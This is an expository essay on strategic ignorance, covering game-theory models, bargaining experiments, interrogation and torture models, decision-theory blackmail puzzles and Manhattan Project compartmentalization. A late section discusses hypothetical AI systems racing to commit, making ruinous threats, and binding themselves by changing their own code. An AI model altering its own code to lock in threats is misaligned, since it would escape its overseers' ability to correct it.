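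The threshold of 2/3 is where two effects balance. Knowing the location reduces the defender's loss by g/4, because the guard can go to the right place. The attacker's knowing it increases that loss by (1 − g)/2. As the guard gets better and g rises, the reduction grows and the increase shrinks, which favors knowing.

Ignorance is less attractive against a weaker adversary. If the attacker extracts the location only with probability x, a defender who knows the location expects to lose (1 − g)(1 + x)/2. When g is 0.5, ignorance is better only if x is more than 0.5. When g is 0.9, ignorance is never better.

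The example also favors ignorance because the guard can choose a vault at the last moment. If the guard had to choose in advance, an attacker who could read the guard's mind would go to the other vault. The defender would then lose the weapon half the time however good the guard was, and ignorance would beat shared knowledge only if g were less than 1/2. Ignorance is also dangerous if the attacker can locate the weapon without the defender's help, perhaps with a radiation detector. The ignorant defender then does worse than in any other case, as the last row of the table shows.

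### Declining to read a report

The defender of the vaults benefits from ignorance because it keeps a fact from the attacker. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) gives an example in which ignorance helps even if the rival knows everything. A government agency wants to buy internet connectivity and is equally likely to need solution E or solution F. It publishes a report that lets bidders work out which one it needs. A small company can invest in technology for E or for F, which lets it bid low, or it can invest in nothing and bid high. A large company doesn't invest and bids either high or low. If the agency needs E, the payoffs are as follows, with the small company's first.

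| Small company | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in E | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Does not invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in F | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If the agency needs F, the first and third rows swap. A small company that has read the report will invest in the right solution because, whatever the large company does, this pays 1 more than not investing. The large company expects this and bids low, so the small company gets 1.

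If the small company has not read the report, investing in either solution is a gamble that yields 1.5 on average when the large company bids high and −0.5 when it bids low. Not investing yields 2 and 0, so it is better in both cases. The large company can then safely bid high, even if it has read the report, and the small company gets 2. The large company's payoff also rises from 1 to 2. The agency is worse off, because it gets neither low bids nor a tailored solution.

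The small company has to make its ignorance visible, for example by submitting its bid before the report comes out. Taneva and Wiseman assume that the other players see the choice not to look and that no one can reverse it. Otherwise the small company would do best to read the report in secret and invest, which would pay 3 against a high bid. A mind reader could see that the company had not read the report yet, but the company could still read it later. If it bids early, the report comes too late to use.

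The information provider may also change what it offers because people might ignore it. Taneva and Wiseman show that the provider may do best to add redundant or even counterproductive information to keep people willing to look. In some games, the option to refuse information leaves every player worse off, even when the provider is trying to help them. So the option can help one bidder in one auction without being good for bidders in general.

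### Experiments with willing ignorance

These models assume that players can work out each other's reasoning, and several laboratory experiments have tested whether real people do. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025, *Strategic commitment to forgo information*) showed each pair of participants two games and asked each person whether they wanted to learn, for free, which one they were about to play. Each person was told the other's choice before the game began. Some pairs saw two games of common interest, some saw two games of conflicting interests, and the rest saw one of each. The participants understood that information could hurt them, and in particular that refusing it could lead the other player to cooperate more. They tended to refuse information as predicted for rational players.

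*Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010) reports an experiment in which two people claim shares of a sum of money and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the total. A responder who sees that the other person has claimed nearly everything can do no better than claim what is left, so the responder is better off committing in advance to not seeing the claim. Participants learned to do this, but only after a substantial time.

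Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested Schelling's suggestion that ignorance can be a strength in bargaining in an experiment with 592 participants in Cologne. A proposer offered a responder one of two divisions of money, and if the responder refused, both got nothing. Option A paid the proposer €6, slightly more than option B. Half the time, option A was also better for the responder. In the other half, their interests conflicted, because option A left the responder only €1 while option B divided the money almost equally. The responder always knew which case applied.

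Nine out of 16 proposers offered option A when the experimenters told them about a conflict, compared with 15 out of 16 when they could not know. In other versions, proposers could choose whether to find out. In one of these, an attempt failed half the time, so the responder could not tell whether an ignorant proposer had meant to stay ignorant. Responders were more willing to accept option A in a conflict if the proposer hadn't known about it.

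| Version | Accepted A from a proposer who knew | Accepted A from a proposer who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters decided | 11 of 16 (69%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Proposer decided | 14 of 35 (40%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Proposer decided, but attempts could fail | 8 of 20 (40%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |

The difference in the middle row could easily be chance (p = 0.33), and the other two are only suggestive (p = 0.08 for each, with a one-sided test for the first). About 24 percent of proposers chose to stay ignorant when the responder would see whether they knew, compared with 12 percent when the responder would never find out. This suggests that some proposers stayed ignorant to influence the responder. One proposer wrote, "I did not reveal to have an excuse for offering option A".

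Choosing ignorance may not have earned proposers more money. A proposer who found out about a conflict could offer option B, which paid only slightly less than option A. In the version where the experimenters told proposers the situation, all 16 responders accepted option B. Ignorance can also be a weakness in bargaining. Conrads and Irlenbusch mention a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers to people they knew were unaware of how much money was at stake.

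The Cologne responders also gave way for a different reason than the row player in Osborne's game. They seem to have forgiven an unfair offer because the proposer had not intended it, whereas the row player responds only to payoffs, like a robber who leaves a clerk alone because the clerk can't open the safe. Ignorance would also be a weaker excuse to a mind reader, who would know that it was deliberate. Acceptance was highest when the proposer could not have known, lower when the responder was unsure, and lowest when the responder knew that the proposer had chosen ignorance, although only 12 responders were in that last group.

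## Ignorance as protection from threats and interrogation

The bidders and bargainers who gained from ignorance faced rivals who wanted better terms. Robbers and interrogators also threaten harm. Ignorance can protect their victims more simply, because a threat achieves nothing against someone who cannot comply.

Schelling was interested in threats that the threatener has no reason to carry out, before or after the event. A robber who shoots a clerk for not opening a safe gets no money and faces a murder charge. The threat is useful only if it can make the clerk open the safe, and a robber who has read the shop's notice knows that the clerk can't.

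### Being unable to comply

Schelling gave several examples of people who are safer because they lack some power. Some trucks carried the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". A time lock keeps a bank vault shut until a set hour, whatever a robber does to the manager. A rule at Yale protected instructors by denying them the power to change a grade once they had recorded it. Ignorance is one form of this inability. Threatening a late-night shop clerk who doesn't know the safe's combination is as useless as threatening the bank manager, who may know exactly how the time lock works but can't open it early.

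The secret ballot works differently. A voter can vote as a thug demands but can't prove it afterward, so the thug can't punish only those who disobeyed. Schelling noted that the secrecy has to be mandatory, which makes it harder for voters to sell their votes. If voters could waive it, the thug would demand that they do. Even with mandatory secrecy, the thug can punish a whole village if his candidate loses there. Schelling described a similar solution for bribery, in which buyers who can't see individual votes pay only if their candidate wins.

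### Being out of reach

A threat also has to reach its target. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom without contacting the victim's family. Schelling suggested a law that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, though he admitted it might be impractical. Employers can protect watchmen by rotating them or assigning them in random pairs, because a thief who doesn't know who will be on duty can't threaten or bribe that person beforehand.

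Here the target doesn't know about the threat but may well know the secret. The watchman may have all the keys, so the protection ends once the threat gets through, whereas the clerk can't open the safe no matter how many threats arrive. But being out of reach can help someone whose job requires them to hold a secret. Schelling thought it could work even for people who obviously cut their own communication lines to avoid a threat.

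Conrads and Irlenbusch give the example of two people about to collide on a crowded street. If one is distracted, the other has to step aside. Some people may exploit this by looking at the ground on purpose, but if both do it, they collide.

### Showing it in time

A clerk who can't open the safe is protected only if the robber knows this before making a threat. In Schelling's account, the time to show an inability is before the threatener has made a commitment. After that, it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives. A robber who sees the notice in the shop window can walk on, but one who learns about the safe after pulling a gun has already committed a crime in front of a witness. If the robber has also sworn to accomplices to shoot anyone who refuses, both sides may lose.

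The clerk knows equally little in both cases, and only the timing differs. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, points out that game theorists often reduced a game to a single simultaneous choice of plans, which tends to hide questions of information and timing. The theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later credited Schelling as the first to see how much depends on whether people can make firm commitments.

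Commitments are especially dangerous when both sides make them at the same time. Schelling imagined people bargaining by letter, with each offer becoming final once signed. If a buyer willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house signs a letter offering at most $16,000, while the seller signs one demanding $19,000, the letters cross in the mail and a sale that would have benefited both can no longer happen. If each independently signs such a letter half the time, they deadlock in a quarter of cases. A buyer who can't receive letters has the advantage if the seller knows this, because only the seller can then prevent a deadlock.

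Erasing a secret can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a defender destroys the only copy of a key on the same day that an extortionist publicly vows to kill a hostage unless they receive the key. The defender can no longer comply, but the extortionist is still publicly committed to killing the hostage.

A bargaining experiment in which the responder could refuse to see the other person's claim shows how much visibility matters. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), an early account of the experiment, reports people's average earnings when they had 100 points to divide.

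| Responder's choice | Responder earned | Proposer earned |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to look, and the proposer knew | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Looked, and the proposer knew | 31.2 | 45.9 |
| Refused to look, and the proposer did not know | 21.4 | 23.8 |
| Looked, and the proposer did not know | 33.7 | 46.6 |

Proposers who knew that the responder had refused to look usually claimed half. When proposers couldn't tell whether the responder had looked, they claimed about 60 points on average. Responders who had refused to look claimed about 49, so the two claims often added up to more than 100 and both got nothing. Responders chose whether to look, so some of the difference may reflect which responders chose to look and which refused. Still, a hidden refusal could not influence the proposer, which fits Neyman's theorem that secret knowledge can't hurt the person who has it.

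### Silence under interrogation

Unlike a shop, which can post a notice about its safe, a person has no comparable way to show what they don't know. Baliga and Ely (2016), in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, modeled an interrogator who can't tell an ignorant suspect from a silent one. In each round, the interrogator demands some information and tortures the suspect if the suspect doesn't provide it. Torture has drawbacks for the interrogator, such as moral revulsion, legal risk or less time for other suspects. The interrogator can check whatever a suspect reveals, so an ignorant suspect gains nothing by making things up. The interrogator can commit to only one round at a time.

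Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack is two rounds away and that 60 of every 120 suspects know about it. A round of torture lowers the suspect's payoff by 3 and the interrogator's by 1. Each unit of information revealed raises the interrogator's payoff by 1 and lowers the suspect's by 1, and the informed suspects know more than two rounds could extract from them. In equilibrium, 40 of the 60 informed suspects confess in the first round. They reveal 3 units then and have to reveal 3 more in the second round, because they have shown that they know something.

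| | Informed and silent | Ignorant | Chance that a silent suspect is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| After round one | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| After round two | 0 | 60 | 0% |

If a suspect is informed with probability μ, and an informed suspect confesses in this round with probability q, silence lowers the probability that the suspect is informed to μ(1 − q)/(1 − μq). Here μ is 1/2 and q is 2/3, so the probability falls to 1/4.

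A second round is then only just worthwhile, because the interrogator expects to gain 60 units from the 20 remaining informed suspects and lose 60 by torturing the 60 ignorant ones. If more than 40 had confessed in the first round, a second round would not have been worthwhile and the interrogator would have stopped. But then informed suspects would have done better to stay silent, losing 3 instead of 6, so they can't all confess in the first round.

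The ignorant suspects go through both rounds and lose 6 each, as much as the informed ones. Their ignorance protects the secret but not the suspects themselves. If fewer than a quarter of suspects knew anything, the interrogator would expect to lose more than they gained from even one round, so the interrogation would never start. A covert network can therefore protect all its members by keeping most of them ignorant, as long as its enemies know that most are ignorant.

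An interrogator who could commit to both rounds in advance would do better. All 60 informed suspects would reveal 6 units immediately, and the interrogator's net gain would rise from 160 to 240. The interrogator would then know that anyone still silent was ignorant, but the plan would require torturing them anyway, because informed suspects talk only if they expect to be punished for silence. Baliga and Ely's interrogator can't keep to such a plan, since torturing someone who plainly knows nothing would reduce the net gain and yield no information.

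Without a deadline, confessing is also risky because it proves that the suspect knows something and invites further demands. If the rounds are short enough, one possible equilibrium is that nobody confesses and the interrogator never tries. Even in the interrogator's best equilibrium, the number of rounds is limited. With the costs used here and even odds at the start, Baliga and Ely's equations allow at most five, however valuable the secret is. Shortening the rounds doesn't change this limit, so an interrogator who reconsiders every hour can threaten only five hours of torture, compared with five days for one who reconsiders daily. As the rounds get shorter, the value of torture falls toward zero.

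These results depend on how much the suspect cares about the secret. A shop clerk loses very little by giving up a safe's combination, so a clerk who knows it will probably open the safe at the first threat, and one who doesn't open it is probably ignorant. At the other extreme, a suspect might hold an indivisible secret, such as the code that stops a bomb, and would rather endure one more round than reveal it. According to the model, that suspect never talks, so the interrogator never begins. But the model assumes that suspects calculate calmly, and people in pain may not.

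The basic model also assumes that the interrogator knows how much information an informed suspect has. In reality, someone who has revealed everything may have no way to prove it. Baliga and Ely argue that torture is worth even less to an interrogator who is unsure how much the suspect knows. That doesn't help a person who knows one small fact but whose captors believe they know more.

An interrogator who offers to pay for information can separate the informed from the ignorant without hurting anyone, because people who have no information earn nothing. Baliga and Ely show that a series of small payments can work well, but only if torture is not an option. If it is, a suspect who takes the first payment reveals that they are informed, and the interrogator then prefers to use threats.

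### If the interrogator can read minds

A mind reader would immediately see which 60 of the 120 suspects knew the secret and would learn it from them, so the secret is safe only if everyone is ignorant. Torturing either group would then yield no further information. The ignorant suspects are therefore safer with a mind reader than with an ordinary interrogator, who would have put them through two rounds of torture.

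This assumes that reading a mind takes no effort and does no harm. Some kinds of extraction take effort and do harm, as when police have to break down a door and seize a computer to find out whether it holds anything. Suppose the adversary loses 1 unit by searching and gains 6 if it finds something useful. If half of all computers hold something useful, the expected gain from a search is 3, which exceeds the loss, so the adversary searches every computer, including the empty ones. If only one in ten does, the expected gain is 0.6, which is less than the loss, so the adversary searches none. An empty computer therefore protects its owner from a search only if the adversary already has good reason to think it is empty.

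Only some of Schelling's examples work against a mind reader. A time lock still works, because nothing in the manager's mind can open the vault early. The secret ballot fails, because the adversary can see how each person voted and punish only those who disobeyed. Someone whom messages can't reach is still protected if the adversary can read thoughts but can't send them, though nobody can pretend that a message never arrived. Rotating watchmen works only if nobody knows the schedule in advance, for instance because the watchmen draw lots at the start of each shift.

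Mind reading also doesn't prevent harm done for purposes other than getting information. Baliga and Ely set aside torture meant to terrorize people or to force false confessions, but they do consider handing the interrogation to someone who enjoys it. A mild sadist will keep torturing silent suspects even when it is certain they know nothing. This gives suspects who do know something a reason to talk, but it also means the sadist will torture people whenever there is no information to extract. A sadist who enjoys torture enough won't even ask for information. Proof that the victim is ignorant would not stop such a person.

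### Forcing the defender to find out

An adversary may respond to a defender's ignorance by demanding that the defender learn the secret. For example, a robber can threaten to burn down a shop unless the clerk gets the safe's combination from the owner by tomorrow. Such a threat can work if the clerk is able to get the combination, even though the clerk cannot reveal it now.

An ordinary robber would have trouble forcing the clerk to get the secret from the owner. The clerk has to be free to leave, could go to the police, and might come back claiming that the owner had refused. Schelling observed that when people can't see whether someone has kept a bargain, they have to base the bargain on something they can see, as when a firm pays salespeople for sales instead of effort. The robber would likewise have to punish every failure, even after an honest attempt. A mind reader could instead demand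 a sincere attempt, and would know if the clerk didn't make one. So although mind reading makes the clerk safer from interrogation, it also makes it easier to force the clerk to run the errand.

The ability to learn a secret can be a liability, because an adversary can demand that it be used. In one of Schelling's games, the ability to make a commitment is a disadvantage for a similar reason. Two people have two matters to settle, one after the other. A threat about the first matter can't control what the victim does in the second, because by then the threatener has nothing left to threaten with. But if the victim can make a binding promise about the second matter in advance, the threatener can demand that promise while the threat still works.

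How well ignorance protects against such demands depends on whether the secret is arbitrary or derivable. No one can recover a destroyed random key, even under threat, but a physicist can be forced to measure critical mass again. The shop's combination is arbitrary, but the owner still knows it. Schelling warned that most contractual commitments only shift the negotiation to a third party, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach. Similarly, a determined robber may go to the owner's house if the clerk doesn't know the combination.

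### Punishing people for not knowing

An adversary might also punish people for choosing ignorance, in order to deter others from doing the same. Suppose each punishment uses 100 units of the adversary's resources and each secret it can extract is worth 30 units. The punishment yields no information from the victim, but it is worthwhile if it persuades at least four other people to go on holding their secrets. A mind reader can target these punishments more precisely than an ordinary interrogator, because it can tell who avoided the information deliberately and who never came across it.

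The adversary has to convince others that it will carry out the punishment every time, even though each punishment is a loss on its own. Baliga and Ely discuss whether an interrogator could build such a reputation over many cases. One obstacle is that torture usually takes place in secret, so later suspects can't tell whether the interrogator carried out earlier threats. If it were public, voters would object to the torture of innocent people. These obstacles apply mainly to governments that answer to voters, since a criminal gang can advertise what it does to people who destroy their keys.

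The warning also has to reach people before they choose. Someone who has already destroyed a key can't respond to a new policy of punishing people who destroy their keys, and as Schelling pointed out, threatening a person who is already committed can only guarantee an outcome that is bad for both sides. An adversary that announces its policy while many people are destroying their keys must therefore either punish people too late to affect their choices or lose its reputation for carrying out threats.

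Ignorance is harder to deter when the law imposes it. Washington State requires shops to have drop-safes, so the clerk did not make that decision, and hurting the clerk influences the owner only if the owner cares about the clerk or fears losing staff. An owner who gave in would also have to break the law and take down the required notice in the window. Like the voter who can't waive ballot secrecy, the clerk is safer because someone else makes the choice.

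## Adversaries who can predict the decision itself

A predictor, an adversary that can forecast decisions, may know before a shop owner does when the owner will empty the safe. The owner can prevent this by leaving the decision to chance, so that even the owner doesn't know the plan until it is time to act.

### Tossing a coin

In the game of matching pennies, a predictor and a defender each lay down a coin. The predictor wins $1 from the defender if both coins show the same side and loses $1 if they don't. If the defender chooses a side beforehand and the predictor guesses it with probability p, the defender loses an average of 2p − 1 dollars a round, or 80 cents when p is 0.9. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin at the last moment and leaves it as it lands, the predictor wins half the time and the average loss is zero. Tossing the coin also means giving up any profit from a bad predictor,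 such as the 20 cents a round that choosing beforehand would earn against one who is right only 40 percent of the time.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with a book in 1944, recommended random play to keep an opponent from discovering a player's choice. Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, call this the "classical concealment role of mixing". A mixed strategy sets only the probability of each act, so an opponent who discovers it learns the odds without learning the act. If the opponent must guess which side of a coin a player will show, a player who shows heads half the time loses nothing when the opponent discovers the odds, but one who shows heads 60 percent of the time will lose 60 percent of rounds to an opponent who knows it.

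Reny and Robson's model combines this view with a later one that began with John Harsanyi, in which players don't need to randomize. Each player has private reasons that determine the choice, and it looks random only to the opponent. A mind reader could see those reasons, so only real chance gives protection.

The result of the toss must neither exist nor be computable from anything that exists until the defender uses it. If the defender tosses ten coins on Sunday to settle the next ten days and memorizes the results, a mind reader can learn all ten that night. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between two towns and then walks for an hour, the mind reader can learn the choice at the start and use that hour to get there first.

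Computers usually produce random-looking numbers by calculation from a starting number, called a seed. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Results of 8 or more count as heads, and the rest as tails. From a seed of 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15, or tails, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads. An adversary that knows the rule and reads the seed can compute every later toss. An adversary that knows only the rule can try every seed and identify the right one from the first four tosses, because no other seed starts with tails, tails, heads, heads. Good generators have far too many possible seeds to try, but an adversary that can read machines will find the seed stored there.

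*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses an old story to show what a truly random coin can be worth. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted which city he will be in and will go there, so the man survives only if the prediction is wrong. If he decides by thinking, or by a mental coin that Death can predict, he dies. In a version due to the philosopher Arif Ahmed, he can pay $1 for a coin that even Death can't predict. The coin gives him an even chance of survival, and since he values his life at $1,000, that is worth $499 after the price of the coin.

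Under causal decision theory, in which only an act's effects count, the man should not buy the coin. Death's choice is already made, so it is treated as fixed, and the city that seems safer is worth $500 or more. Levinstein and Soares think this is plainly wrong, since the man knows he will die without the coin. They also apply the philosopher James M. Joyce's form of the theory to a version in which fleeing costs $1. The man deliberates until he is 50.05 percent confident that he will stay, because at that point the two cities look equally good. If he then chooses by a mental coin flip with those odds, he sometimes pays to flee, and Death meets him every time.

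### Plans that take time to prepare

Many decisions can't be left to a last-second coin toss. Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, quotes the tennis player Andre Agassi on how he read Boris Becker's serve. Becker stuck out his tongue just before he tossed the ball. From one side of the court, a tongue in the middle of the lip meant a serve down the middle or at the body, and a tongue in the corner meant a wide one. Becker, who used to tell his wife "it's like he reads my mind", didn't know he was doing it.

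Kuhle adds a preparation stage to matching pennies. Each side prepares an act, gets a report on what the other is preparing, and then chooses to go ahead or start again. They act only when both choose to go ahead. Each side makes that choice only if it would win against the reported act. Only one side can win, so they act only when exactly one report is wrong.

Suppose the first side's reports are right with probability p and the second's with probability q. The first side wins when only the second's report is wrong, which has probability p(1 − q), and loses when only its own is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)q. If p is 3/4 and q is 2/3, these probabilities are 1/4 and 1/6, so the first side wins three contests out of five. A naive player on that side would expect to win three out of four because they would overlook that the other side is also waiting for a good moment. The two sides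 agree to act in about 21 percent of attempts, and they would never agree to act if both had perfect reports.

A robber, however, doesn't wait for the clerk's consent. If one side can force the contest, it wins whenever its report is right, and the other side's reports are useless because that side can't withdraw. A mind reader who can choose the moment will therefore always beat a defender whose act needs visible preparation.

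Kuhle finds that decoys, such as inflatable tanks, are most valuable against an opponent who can force a contest. Suppose the opponent's reports are right 3/4 of the time, and decoys replace a third of them. If the decoys always point the wrong way, accuracy falls to 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/2. If decoys replace half the reports, a quarter of them should point the right way, or the opponent could gain by believing the opposite of every report. Decoys wouldn't fool a mind reader, because whoever places them knows what they hide. Against a mind reader, the defender has to prepare for every option and choose one at random at the last moment, as a tennis player might by practicing one motion that can produce either serve.

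### Random patrols

Guards can often do this easily, since a patrol that is ready to go to one building can usually go to another. But the odds need to reflect what each place is worth. Suppose an undetected attack on terminal A would do 3 units of damage and one on terminal B would do 1, and a single dog team stops any attack where it is posted. If the team is always at A, the attacker goes to B and the loss is 1. If the team chooses by tossing a fair coin, the attacker goes to A and the expected loss is 1.5, which is worse than always guarding A. The best policy is to be at A with probability 3/4. The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever terminal is attacked, and the attacker gains nothing by knowing the odds.

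In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose the times and places of road checkpoints and dog patrols in this weighted way. Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether the schedules work. The program's designers calculated that the weighted schedules would do better than evenly random ones. This is weak evidence, because the calculation relied on the same kind of estimates of attackers' aims that the program uses to set the odds.

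Officers facing a mind reader would have to draw each assignment by lot as they set out.

### Deciding before the threat arrives

By contrast, someone facing blackmail gains if the blackmailer can foresee a refusal. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a trading program whose source code falls into the hands of a researcher who can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will do this only if sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is the smaller loss, so a program that compares only the losses from that point on will pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not release it if the program were going to refuse.

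Soares and Fallenstein therefore recommend choosing a policy, a rule that gives an act for every observation the program might make. The program picks the rule as if it had not yet observed anything, and follows it even after learning that the virus is out. Like the juror who disregards improper evidence, the program does not use what it knows. This doesn't work against extraction, but it works against prediction because the blackmailer cares about what the program would do, regardless of what the program knows.

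Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer sometimes predicts wrongly. If the blackmailer predicts payers and refusers equally well, with accuracy r, a payer loses 100r million dollars on average and a refuser loses 150(1 − r) million. Refusing is better if r is more than 0.6. Against a poor predictor, a firm policy of refusal mostly leads to more damage.

Adopting the policy may still work after the adversary has copied the code, because someone who reads the old copy may be able to see that the program would later bind itself to refuse. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a program that follows causal decision theory won't bind itself this way, because it regards the stolen copy's behavior as outside its control.

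Levinstein and Soares describe a subtler scheme called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and writes a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

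If she gets the letter, she should pay according to evidential decision theory, since paying would be proof that the house has no termites. But paying only changes in which cases the letter comes, not whether the house has termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1 percent.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
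| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Refusing saves $990 on average. The formulas in *Cheating Death in Damascus* give $1,000 because they count the payment even when no letter comes. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, an investor faces a 0.4 percent chance of losing $150 million in a scandal, and the letter demands $100 million. A policy of paying loses $99.6 million more on average than a policy of refusing.

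A homeowner who doubted her resolve could leave such letters unopened. She can't pay a demand she hasn't read, so she would save the same $990. Ignorance is worth far more in Isaacs and Levinstein's example, where a player pays $1 not to learn what is in a closed box. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and a clear box holds $1,000. A player who follows evidential decision theory will take both boxes after seeing what is in the closed one, whatever it is. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty. A player who doesn't look will very probably take only the closed box and find the million.

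A player who could stick to a policy would not need this protection. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that even a player who sees a full box should take only that box, because predictors fill boxes only for people who would do so. Under their theory, people should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever someone runs or models it.

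The theory is controversial. The referee who published *On Functional Decision Theory* thinks it is wrong, and Levinstein and Soares concede that it still lacks a full account of what would follow if a procedure gave a different output, or of how similar two procedures must be. The $990 figure doesn't depend on whether the theory is right. An agent following causal decision theory also refuses to pay when the termite letter arrives, and anyone choosing a policy before then would choose to refuse.

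### Threats from an adversary who never makes contact

Some writers on decision theory worry about acausal extortion, in which the extortioner and the victim influence each other only through predictions. The extortioner may be too distant in time or space to communicate with its victims. A person might still reason that it could exist, work out what it would want, and comply for fear that it would harm something they care about.

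The simplest defense is not to work out what the threat would be. A threat can't influence someone who never works out what it is, so an extortioner that can predict its victims knows that carrying it out would achieve nothing. This resembles Schelling's cases of people whom a threat can't reach, except that here the victim would have to work out the threat as well as receive it.

Someone who has already worked out a demand can't use this defense and would have to rely on a policy of refusal. But the reasoning may not produce a usable demand, because one imaginable extortioner might punish people for doing what another requires, and nobody has much basis for judging which is likelier. One may still be likelier than the other, so uncertainty alone is a weaker defense than never responding to such threats. Refusing to model a distant party also rules out any cooperation that depends on each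 side predicting the other.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed a version of this defense in which an AI system does not simulate the other side until it has made a commitment. Within four days, its author had found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and no longer claimed that the defense made the other side's influence easy to resist.

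### Racing to commit

If both sides commit before looking, their commitments may be incompatible, like the crossed letters in Schelling's house sale. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about consequences have a strong incentive to commit before looking. Such agents threaten others whenever it works, and give in to threats that others have already made binding. Suppose two of them are dividing 100 units and get nothing if their demands total more than 100. If one learns that the other is bound to demand 80, it can do no better than accept 20, so each wants to commit first.

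Who goes first in this race depends on how much each side has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Both sides are therefore under pressure to commit while still ignorant.

Good intentions may not prevent a deadlock. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullying but define it by different standards of fairness. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing time, and the first can use at most 60. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two shares, which gives each system 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the shares proportional to the most each system could get, here 60 and 100, which gives the first 37.5 and the second 62.5. If the first system is committed to the Nash solution and the second to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they demand 112.5 units in total, and each regards the other as a bully.

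One objection is that any system clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this and make a better commitment. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo replies that the system would have to think about the other side first, while the incentive is to commit before doing so. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that they sometimes do, and that an AI system might bind itself far more firmly than a person can by changing its own code. He isn't certain that the problem is large, and the argument applies less to agents who care about their reputations or about how a threat came about.

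Conditional commitments are one possible remedy. In the computing example, each system could promise to reduce its demand by the amount of any overlap. The demands of 50 and 62.5 overlap by 12.5, so the systems would get 37.5 and 50. They would waste 12.5 units instead of all 100. Neither could gain by exaggerating its demand, because the overlap would grow by the same amount. The 2025 forum post still expresses hope for a similar way to keep a small overlap between commitments from escalating to disaster.

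Deadlocks also arise because each side has private information. The first system might hide its 60-unit limit, since revealing it could encourage the second to demand more. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents who can commit to reveal a private fact only if the others' commitments meet certain conditions. The first system could disclose its limit only to a partner already bound not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under some conditions, such agents can reach outcomes where no alternative would be better for everyone.

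This remedy works only if the two sides can check each other's commitments, which is easier for computer programs than for people. Before committing, each side must also consider what the other might do, and an agent that fears losing the race may be unwilling to wait. A compulsory delay could help. Each side would announce a commitment, then later confirm or withdraw it after seeing the other's. But the two sides might then race to be the first to confirm.

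## Dividing a secret so that no one person holds it

A shop clerk can do the job without knowing the safe's combination, but thousands of people have to know something about an atomic bomb to build one. An army can use compartmentalization to limit how much each of them knows, so an adversary who captures or recruits one person gets only that person's part.

### Building a bomb in pieces

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, gave people only the classified information their jobs required, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center. Employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work.

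The army also broke up the blueprints for production plants so that each person saw as little as possible of the whole. It barred firms that took equipment orders from making and assembling an item in the same place, and plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Most workers didn't know exactly what their plant made. At one plant, officials gave them a plausible but false explanation.

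Compartmentalization extended to Congress. In early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, more than the army could take from its usual budget without explanation. The secretary of war and two colleagues briefed three House leaders in February, and Senate leaders received the same briefing in June. This small group kept nearly all other members of Congress from knowing what they were funding.

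General Groves, who ran the project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The project's investigators found no sign of German or Japanese espionage, though this is weak evidence that compartmentalization worked if neither country tried very hard. The Soviet Union did try, and it got information from laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. Its greatest success was at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team there, gave Soviet agents a substantial part of the technical knowledge.

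American counterintelligence learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports that the project's 1944 internal history expressed confidence that quick action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. The project counted more than 1,500 leak investigations (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, 2014). Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, and the National Counterintelligence Center puts the cases of espionage at about a hundred.

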